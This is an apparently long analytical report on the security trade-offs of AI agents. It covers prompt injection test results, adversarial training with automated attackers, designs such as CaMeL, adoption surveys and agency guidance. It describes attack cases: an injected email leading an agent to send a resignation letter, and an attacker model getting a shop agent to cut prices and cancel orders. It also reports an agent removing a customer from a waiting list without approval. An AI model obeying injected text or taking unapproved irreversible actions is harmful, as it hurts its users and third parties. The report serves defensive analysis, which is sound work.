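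Using agents more could cancel some of the benefit, but probably not all of it. The testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. A 25% increase in code changes is much smaller than that. However, each mistake could do more damage if an agent keeps building on it overnight.

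The other reading is that unattended work had become part of the product, and Anthropic then chose a form of oversight to fit it. The company's original account supports this. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode should replace the option to skip permissions "without bringing back interruptions". It acknowledged that the mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. Auto mode was meant for people who were already skipping the checks, and for tasks where manual approval wasn't worth the trouble. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers.

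Anthropic justified the new default by comparing auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts. That fairly describes what the old default achieved, but approval prompts could have worked differently. Claude Code could have stopped only for a few serious actions and explained each in plain language, much as Kunsman and Magnussen have arranged for themselves. Anthropic's figures on plans, and Yan's experiment, suggest that people would pay more attention to such requests. However, an agent running overnight may finish nothing by morning if it stops even twice to wait for approval.

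Vendors could also rely more on fixed boundaries. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that researchers have proposed many designs that firmly enforce rules or rarely prompt users, while commercial agents often offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to constant approval prompts. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability and because work that needs the network breaks the isolation.

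The evidence fits both readings. Auto mode probably made Claude Code safer than it had been with prompts that people ignored. But that doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a safer design that interrupted users more, and its stated aim of avoiding interruptions suggests that it would have been reluctant to.

The October extension has less evidence behind it. Anthropic says its published data apply specifically to Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers approving technical commands. Many people use the other Claude apps for email, documents and errands. They may be worse than programmers at judging a shell command, but they can tell whether an email is going to the right person. Yan's participants did about as well as the automated reviewer at that kind of supervision.

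## Keeping every capability by making the agent resist attack

Limits on sending make an agent less useful, and approval prompts take up its user's time. If the agent reliably ignored injected instructions, the vendor could leave every capability on without interrupting the user. AI companies have therefore put great effort into training models to resist these instructions. Some researchers have instead designed systems in which a stranger's text can't determine the agent's actions even when it fools the model.

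### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI first trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which returned a record of how the agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker then improved the draft and tried again. Outside attackers have less to learn from because OpenAI doesn't publish the agent's full reasoning.

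In one attack this process found, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, released it to all Atlas users, and planned to keep repeating the cycle.

OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when possible, and not to tell it to go through their email and do whatever was needed. Users who follow this advice lose some of the convenience that makes the agent valuable.

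*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that OpenAI had built by July 2026. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their original tasks. Without that last condition, a model could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything. In a copy of a public attack contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

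OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and reported that the Sol version of the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic puts Sol's failure rate at 3.77% for indirect attacks, which are hidden in an email or a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that further training cut the failure rate on indirect attacks from 3.77% to 0.21%.

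GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. But that is a one-time expense for the vendor, and it protects every customer. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6's normal abilities did not suffer. In the cost model, training is attractive even when the engineering is expensive, because customers lose almost nothing. OpenAI's standard for success reflects this, since it did not count robustness as useful if it came from limiting the model, writing that "a model that does less is naturally harder to attack".

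### What the tests measure

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

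With safeguards off, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude average amounts to about two successes across three models with 720 attempts each, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and Claude's resistance in this test came mainly from the model itself. OpenAI's reviewer contributed more, preventing over two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

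The true success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. But the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent tests, a true rate of about 4% would have the same chance of producing no successes.

Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. It connected both companies' agents to the browser with its own software, so the test did not include the protections in the vendors' browser extensions. Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, later tried a targeted attack on auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time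 on a small sample. The results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of existing attacks worked, while Rehberger searched for an attack that would succeed.

Anthropic's own tests show rapid progress. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan. But resistance varies across the industry. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested many models, including some older ones, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

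*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much an attack's success depends on whether the attacker can learn from failure. The paper tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts adapted to each model. The table gives rounded attack success rates for four of the models. The last two columns divide the adapted attacks into those that tried to change the agent's answer and those that tried to change something in an application.

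| Model | Fixed attack | Adapted attacks | Changing an answer | Changing an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

GPT-5.5 did best against the fixed attacks, so a buyer who saw only those results would have ranked it above Sonnet 5. But it failed more than twice as often as Sonnet 5 against an attacker who adapted. All four models were better at refusing to change an application than at keeping a stranger's text out of their answers. Barracuda's invoice email needed only a false answer to succeed, so training may leave the same gap that limits on sending leave.

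Newer models still fail against a strong enough attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human testers are running out of ways to beat the best models. Attacks from Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its outer defences off, resisted the strongest automated attacker in only 66% of scenarios. The attackers' goals were random, mostly harmless actions, which a model may resist less firmly than theft, so the 34% failure rate doesn't predict real losses. Argon resisted much better when weaker models ran the attack, which suggests that attackers will also benefit from progress in AI.

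Adversarial training is also limited by the attacks the attacker has learned to make. In Trajectory Labs' test, OpenAI's models were more vulnerable when they worked in a browser through screenshots. OpenAI's paper on its attacker, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red had trained less on tasks involving media other than text, which may be part of the reason.

Apollo Research tested how well improvements carry over to new attacks. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's reviewer against one set of Apollo's attacks, Apollo tried another set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

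### Is 99% a failing grade?

If agents met a million hostile messages and pages, GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% failure rate would let through 2,100 attacks, compared with 37,700 at the earlier model's 3.77%. Real attacks may be weaker or stronger than OpenAI's test attacks, and nobody knows how many hostile messages and pages agents meet. But that number will probably grow as more people use agents. If it grew eighteenfold, about as many attacks would succeed as before the improvement.

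Willison has argued that 99% is a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when testers attacked Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have given the attacker a 98% chance of at least one success. The actual rate was 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% with safeguards on. Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if they were independent, because the model resisted some attacks every time.

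The usual reply is that society manages fraud and phishing without eliminating them. OpenAI's comparison with scams implies this, and Herley's figures on phishing show that a crime can be common and still cost the average person little. Besides trying to spot fraud, banks cap transfers, reverse payments and often refund the victim, so an attack they miss usually has a limited cost.

That reply works for an agent that buys groceries with a credit card, but it works badly for one that reads medical records or a company's merger plans, because nobody can reverse a leak. Attacks are also easier to reuse on agents than on people. A trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, but millions of customers may use the same model, and an attack that works on one copy will often work on the others until the vendor retrains it. Different models share weaknesses too. *BrowseSafe++* adapted its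 attacks to each model separately and beat all seven on 28% of the tasks.

Whether 99% resistance is good enough therefore depends on how much a successful attack costs the user. A hypothetical agent might be worth $200 a year to its user and meet 50 hostile pages a year. At 99% resistance, one attack would succeed every two years on average. If each successful attack costs $100, the expected loss is $50 a year and the agent is worth having. If each costs $5,000, the expected loss is $2,500 a year. Even 99.9% resistance would leave an expected loss of $250 a year, so the user would be better off without the agent or with a less powerful one.

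Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, argued in June 2026 that companies should focus on limiting what an agent can do once an attack succeeds. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel recommended short-lived credentials and monitoring that can stop an agent automatically. Fogel also warned that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed.

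### Designs that keep a stranger's text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a 2025 design, tries to guarantee protection without relying on a model to recognise an attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. One model, which never sees the email, turns the request into a plan to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the invoice and supplies the details, but it has no tools. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets, the assistant doesn't forward them, because the plan has no such step and the model reading the email can't send anything.

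The email could still contain a false account number. CaMeL therefore uses ordinary software to run the plan, record where each piece of data came from, and check the data against a policy before every tool call. The policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has saved.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, and agents completed a comparable number of tasks. But AgentDojo is now a weak test of security, since Kurakin and colleagues report that leading models already resist fixed attacks of this kind. CaMeL's main advantage is its guarantee, but it makes agents less flexible because the first model has to plan without seeing the untrusted content. This design suits paying an invoice but not Meta's imaginary research browser, which reads a page and then decides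 what to do next, because the untrusted content is supposed to influence the browser's plan.

CaMeL tracks data with a form of information-flow control, a much older technique that gives data a security label and keeps it attached wherever the data goes. Suppose an assistant reads its owner's calendar, which is labeled "private", and then searches the web for a restaurant near the next meeting. Anything the assistant writes after reading the calendar could contain private details, so the search is labeled "private" too, and a strict policy blocks it. Security researchers call this spread "label creep".

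In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks to see how far a company could reduce label creep by dividing the work among several agents. Letting agents pass data directly to each other instead of through intermediaries helped, and so did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, such as one that handles all the banking. Using more agents also helped but created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190.

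No arrangement fully prevented label creep. The simulation contained no language models. Gregory and colleagues measured lost usefulness by the share of tool calls with a sensitive label, but a labelled call might still be allowed, so their results don't show how many tasks would fail. They also assumed that nothing removes labels, which is why they want to develop safe ways to remove them.

Removing a label means allowing some private information to leave. In the restaurant example, somebody has to decide that a search engine may learn roughly where the meeting is. Information-flow control can enforce that decision far more precisely than switching off web access, but the vendor or its customer still has to choose between privacy and usefulness.

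The choice is easier for an agent with one job. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied symbolic guardrails, which are rules that ordinary software enforces on an agent's actions. For instance, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the software checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked. Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, and five needed more elaborate methods such as information-flow control.

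They then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. The table shows how often the agents broke an enforceable rule when they had only written instructions and how many tasks they completed on the first try. With the guardrails on, the software rejected every action that would have broken one of these rules.

| Agent | Model | Broke a rule without guardrails | Completed tasks without guardrails | Completed tasks with guardrails |
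|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The airline gains could be due to chance, but the other two gains probably were not. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent did better because the software reported which rule the agent had broken, so it could try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. Security did not reduce the number of tasks these agents completed.

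General-purpose agents are harder to protect in this way. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 sets of security and safety tests for such agents and found only one with rules precise enough to check, and those rules applied only to particular tasks. Customers buy ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork partly because they can give them jobs that nobody listed in advance, so a vendor that wrote complete rules for its agent would have to sell a narrower product. The vendor can still enforce rules for a few dangerous actions, as Anthropic does when Cowork asks before deleting files. But software can't easily check whether a summary is true, and Hong and colleagues list made-up information among the problems that symbolic guardrails can't prevent.

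### If resistance became nearly complete

Nearly complete resistance to attacks would change the vendor's calculation. In the email example, suppose attackers cause all $20 million of the data theft and half of the $10 million lost to damaging actions, while honest mistakes cause the other half. If training prevented 99% of the losses from attacks, attackers would cost only $0.25 million a year and mistakes would still cost $5 million. The limits on recipients and links would still cost $5 million but would prevent only $0.16 million of theft, so neither the vendor nor society would want them.

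In that case, the low risk from attacks would be enough to explain why vendors leave an agent's access to email and the web unrestricted, and commercial value would add little to the explanation. The thesis could still be right about the past, since Anthropic and OpenAI both offered agents with this access well before agents resisted nearly all attacks, although Anthropic admitted few users at first.

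Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026 also supports the thesis. If danger decided what vendors restrict, the company with the more vulnerable model should have restricted its agents more. In Trajectory Labs' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was far easier to attack than Anthropic's Claude models. Yet OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on GPT-5.6 that month with access to customers' files and apps, and it has let agents make purchases that Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits for Claude in Chrome. The restrictions don't follow the risk measured in this test, although it is only one test, Anthropic paid for it, and it left out some of the protections in both companies' products.

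Better resistance would also encourage vendors to sell more powerful agents. A company that trusts its model to ignore attackers can let it transfer money from a bank account as well as buy groceries, and customers will give it more valuable work. If successful attacks became twenty times rarer but cost twenty times as much on average, the expected loss would stay the same.

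## What companies allow their agents to do

How much damage a successful attack can do depends largely on what the customer has connected to the agent. ChatGPT Work can read a company's mail or update its sales records only after someone at the company has given it access. Figures on that access would show which capabilities customers pay for and how widely they grant them, but statisticians have mostly measured AI use in general.

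### Why adoption surveys disagree

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of those results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, compared firms by size and found that 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees used AI, averaged over six surveys.

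The Bureau's question, which Willison reproduces, covers AI "in any of its business functions" and lists virtual agents as just one example, along with machine learning and voice recognition. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write an advertisement and a bank whose agents edit customer accounts would both answer yes. In October the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The results of the next two surveys were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term does not seem to have confused many people.

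Other surveys give very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census results with a survey of individual workers and one of business leaders. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys businesses regularly. DSIT, the British technology ministry, hired Technopolis Group and another contractor to interview businesses by telephone for its *AI Adoption Research*. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports on a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents.

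| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | Sep–Oct 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% of firms |
| Business leaders, from Allen | Nov 2025 | Senior leaders at US firms | AI used at the firm | Firms employing 78% of workers |
| Workers, from Allen | Nov 2025 | Individuals in the US | Generative AI used for work | 41% of workers |
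| Yotzov and colleagues | Published Feb 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |
| ONS | Jun 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 35% of firms |
| Technopolis Group | Feb–May 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses | At least one AI technology | 16% of firms |
| CrewAI (vendor), from Digital Commerce 360 | Published Feb 2026 | 500 senior executives | AI agents | 65% of organisations |

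Some of the disagreement arises because one survey counts firms and another counts workers. Suppose 99 firms have 10 employees each, one has 1,000, and only the large one uses AI. Then 1% of firms have adopted AI, but about half of all workers are at a firm that uses it. The real imbalance in the United States is similar. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of workers.

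Allen thinks such differences are probably the main reason the Census figure for late 2025 was 18% while the business leaders' figure was 78%. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment and gets only 32%, so weighting explains about 14 points of the 60-point gap. Allen's other possible explanations presumably account for the rest. Senior leaders may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also feel pressure to report it, and they may count minor uses that Census respondents leave out.

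Figures for agents differ even more. According to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the DSIT survey, 7% of the businesses that used AI had adopted agentic AI, which is about 1% of all businesses. CrewAI's figure, less than a year later, was 65%. Part of the rise is probably real, because the British interviews ended before ChatGPT agent or Claude Cowork existed. But CrewAI asked senior executives, mostly about large enterprises, and it sells agent software, so it benefits from a high number. More of its respondents described adoption as fully scaled or expanding (81%) than said they used agents at all, so some may have understood "adoption" loosely.

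PYMNTS (2026), a trade survey that asked about permission, reports that 98.3% of chief product officers at large companies refused to give agents "meaningful autonomy" in August 2025, but only 63.3% refused in November. Such a large swing in three months may reflect a change in what executives felt they should say. Executives who were open to granting permissions also may not have granted them.

### Reading, writing, running code, sending and spending

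The Census Bureau asked businesses about particular tasks between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 responded, a response rate of around 10%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in a working paper that workers most often used generative AI for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

None of these tasks requires an agent. A worker can paste a document into a chat window and copy out the answer, so many businesses get what they want from AI without giving it access to anything. This is evidence against the idea that customers in general demand broad access. The demand may come from a minority of heavy users, who still matter commercially. OpenAI measures ChatGPT Work usage by how much work each task involves, so a customer who delegates long tasks uses up a plan's allowance faster than one who asks for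 a better opening paragraph.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more direct evidence about agents. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which developers use to build on Claude. Claude classified each call by field, risk and supervision.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Coding agents make many small calls, such as repeated edits to one file, so they probably make up a smaller share of agents than of calls. But customers evidently pay for agents that change files and work with code. At least a million people use Codex outside software development, which suggests that demand extends beyond programmers.

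The messages agents send are harder to count. Anthropic cites emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. If a task took 50 calls and the irreversible ones were spread evenly, an agent would take about two irreversible actions every five tasks. The figure understates the danger of reading data, because retrieving a patient's medical records presumably counts as reversible even though a leak of those records cannot be undone.

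Some companies seem to let agents write messages but not send them. OpenAI says its sales team uses an agent that researches accounts and puts draft follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox. Garner Health has a roughly similar restriction, which stops auto mode from approving emails to other people. In the cost model, this restriction sacrifices little value, because the agent has already done most of the work and a person needs only a few seconds to read the draft and click "Send".

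There is almost no data here on spending by agents. Anthropic found agents trading cryptocurrency but could not tell whether the trades were real, and its main results include no separate figure for purchases. The Census and ONS figures also don't distinguish agents that are allowed to pay invoices from those allowed only to read them.

About 80% of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

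Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Both findings suggest that companies were still cautious at the start of 2026. But Anthropic saw only how its own customers used agents, could not separate real work from security tests, and collected the data before ChatGPT Work went on sale and before auto mode became Claude Code's default.

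### How permissions accumulate

Individual users give agents more freedom as they get used to them. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions had it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By the 750th session, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

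That is a reasonable way to supervise code, which a programmer can test and usually revert. It works less well for emails and payments, because the user has to catch a mistake before they are sent. The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th-percentile turn went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

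An agent's permissions inside a company also grow because people keep adding connections. In ChatGPT Work, users connect mail, calendars, sales databases and internal tools through plugins, and OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest relevant plugins during a conversation. Accepting a suggestion benefits the user immediately, and each connection may look harmless on its own.

The number of ways to steal data through an agent grows faster than the number of its connections. If an agent has p sources of private data, u sources of untrusted content and o outbound channels, an attacker has up to p × u × o routes. A pilot agent that reads one document store and the open web but cannot send anything has 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 routes. With three private sources, two untrusted ones and two outbound channels, there are up to 12 routes, and a third outbound channel raises that to 18. Someone who reviews the request for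 the third channel on its own will miss the six routes it adds.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe a hypothetical attack. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because they record every action under the agent's identity.

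In a second scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component to a customer support agent without reviewing the component's privileges. The agent keeps relying on permission checks it passed at startup, so an attacker who controls the component can use account functions that should need fresh approval, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies present both scenarios as illustrations, and neither shows how often such incidents happen. They also write that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, but give no figures.

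Staff also bring in their own tools. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. In at least 5% of firms, therefore, workers used AI although the firm did not use it in any business function. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while only 35% of businesses reported using it, and it suggests that some employees use these tools independently. Much of this use may be harmless or tacitly accepted, but neither survey separates chatbots that draft letters from unapproved agents connected to work mailboxes, which are a much bigger problem.

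The evidence that companies rarely withdraw access is indirect, because these surveys measure adoption and not removal, but the incentives suggest it is true. When an administrator disconnects an agent from a database, anyone who still needed the connection has to stop work and complains, while a correct decision has no visible result. The agencies' remedy is to make withdrawal automatic, with credentials that expire when the job is complete and extra rights that end with the task that required them. An employee who wants the agent to keep its access has to ask again.

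### What the security agencies advise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May.

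The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations deploying agents give them little access and autonomy at first and increase both gradually. A person should approve any action with serious consequences, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or delete logs without human approval. The agencies also suggest that companies consider simplifying or abolishing a repetitive task before automating it. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency.

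Taken literally, the advice rules out much of what vendors advertise. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Work by describing how its own finance team uses it to close the monthly accounts, and how the software company Zapier used it to trace customers through Zapier's sales database, email and other tools. Company accounts and customer records are sensitive by almost any definition. A vendor that enforced the agencies' rule by default would have to remove the access that makes the product worth buying.

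The agencies do not seem to expect full compliance either. They begin by noting that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and much of the document explains how to protect agents with powerful privileges. For example, they recommend both agreement among several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions, which a company that used agents only for trivial tasks would have little need for.

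Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies' security chiefs, starts instead with what untrusted content an agent reads. If it reads none, Anthropic considers the agent-specific risk close to zero and advises moving quickly. Anthropic then asks what the agent can do and on whose behalf, treating read-only access as a different concern from the power to make changes. This approach would allow an agent to work on a company's confidential accounts as long as no outsider could write anything it reads. The agencies would still object because the data is sensitive.

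Anthropic's test addresses prompt injection more precisely, but it does less to prevent an agent's own mistakes, which can happen without untrusted content. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after an incident in which an agent carrying out a user's request removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval. The agent could not reverse the removal. The directorate told individuals as well to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

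### Spending on agents and on their security

Official surveys don't yet provide enough data to calculate how much companies spend on securing agents for each dollar they spend on using them. The Census Bureau asks qualitative questions, so its results give the share of businesses that chose each answer, not the amount they spent. The ONS hopes to develop separate economic accounts for AI by March 2027, but those may not distinguish security costs.

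CrewAI's vendor survey is a weak substitute. According to Digital Commerce 360, all 500 executives surveyed planned to expand their use of agents in 2026, even though security was among their top concerns, along with integration and reliability. Nearly three-quarters called putting agents into production a critical priority or a strategic imperative. Concern about security evidently led none of them to plan a halt, although it may have changed how they planned to expand.

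Spending on agents and spending on their security would be hard to compare even with better data. A company can see what it pays for agents, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT Work administrators set spending limits for each group of employees. Security costs are harder to add up because they are spread over staff time, logging, reviews and tasks that the company decides not to automate. A business that buys $100,000 of agent services and gives the agents no access to private data has taken the most effective precaution available, but if it therefore spends nothing on monitoring, its security budget will make it look negligent.

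A low ratio is worrying only if more spending would prevent losses greater than the amount spent. Suppose the same business does connect its customer records and spends $5,000 on monitoring. Spending another $10,000 would be worthwhile if it prevented $50,000 in expected losses, but not if it prevented only $4,000. Nobody has reliable loss figures for this calculation, so the business has to set its security budget largely by guesswork, while the agents' benefits appear in its monthly accounts.

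### Whether large customers push for restriction

Large companies have good reason to want limits on agents. They also adopt AI at the highest rates, which gives vendors good reason to listen to them. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu administrators control who can use the agent in ChatGPT Work, which tools it connects to and what it may do. They can restrict its network access, block sensitive actions in connected systems and inspect its conversations and actions. OpenAI had earlier left ChatGPT agent off by default for Enterprise customers.

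These controls are evidence that companies want the option to restrict an agent, which is different from wanting a restricted agent. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies will buy an agent only if they can stop it from sending email, and the other 80 will buy it only if it can send email. A vendor that removed the capability would have 20 customers, and one that offered no way to switch it off would have 80. A vendor that let administrators switch it off could sell to all 100. Vendors therefore tend to respond to pressure from cautious customers by adding settings rather than removing the capability.

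Administrator controls can widen an agent's access. A bank that would never connect its sales records to an unmonitored agent may agree to the connection once it can log every action and block the most dangerous ones. The bank may be right to agree, and the controls may make the connection much safer, but the vendor has also sold more access by meeting the bank's demand for safety.

OpenAI's launch schedule gives little sign that large customers wanted to wait. Enterprise customers were in the first group to get ChatGPT Work on the web and mobile, a few days before the Business and Plus plans. In its plan for smaller businesses, OpenAI had also switched new actions in connected apps from off by default to on by default within weeks that spring. If corporate caution were pushing vendors firmly towards restriction, enterprise customers would get powerful agents later than everyone else and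 with more access switched off. Vendors may still have negotiated stricter terms with particular customers in private.

The protection these controls provide depends on whether administrators use them well, and large organisations may know least about what their staff are doing. In the ONS survey, larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI. Administrators' settings also cover only the company's own accounts. OpenAI offers its desktop app, including Work, on every plan, even the free one. An employee whose administrator has blocked a connection may be able to finish the task on a personal account, where the administrator can neither limit the agent nor see what it did.

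## Security debt and who pays for it

A company that connects an agent to its sales database today and plans to review the permissions next quarter gets the benefit immediately and carries a risk until someone does the review. Programmers call such unfinished work debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, an investment management program, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. *Security Debt* (Geer and Wysopal, 2013) quotes the key sentence, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon rewrite the code. If they don't, every minute they spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest.

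The interest Cunningham had in mind was mainly the programmers' own wasted time. But Allman (2012) points out in *Managing Technical Debt* that whoever takes on technical debt can usually pass the burden to others. Developers move to new projects and leave the code to maintenance staff, and sometimes the burden falls on users.

Allman doesn't consider all such debt a mistake, because a repair is pointless if it costs more than the interest it would save. The University of California, Berkeley, decided not to spend $1 million upgrading an email system that it planned to replace within 12 months. The system went down when disks failed during a busy period in November 2011, but if it had survived the year, the university would probably have saved the money. Allman is much less tolerant of security shortcuts, which can lead to disaster.

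Geer and Wysopal distinguish an ordinary bug, which is triggered by accident, from a vulnerability, which an enemy exploits. They compare a vulnerability to a debt that someone hostile has bought and can call in at the worst possible moment.

### Old flaws in ordinary software

The most detailed measurements come from Veracode, which Wysopal co-founded and which sells software testing and repair tools. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) defines security debt as known vulnerabilities left unresolved for more than a year, and critical debt as the subset that is both severe and easy to exploit. The table adds 2024 figures from a Veracode press release (2024), which described critical debt only as persistent, high-severity flaws.

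| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with security debt | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical debt | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 42% | 49% |
| Time to fix half of all flaws | — | 252 days | 243 days |

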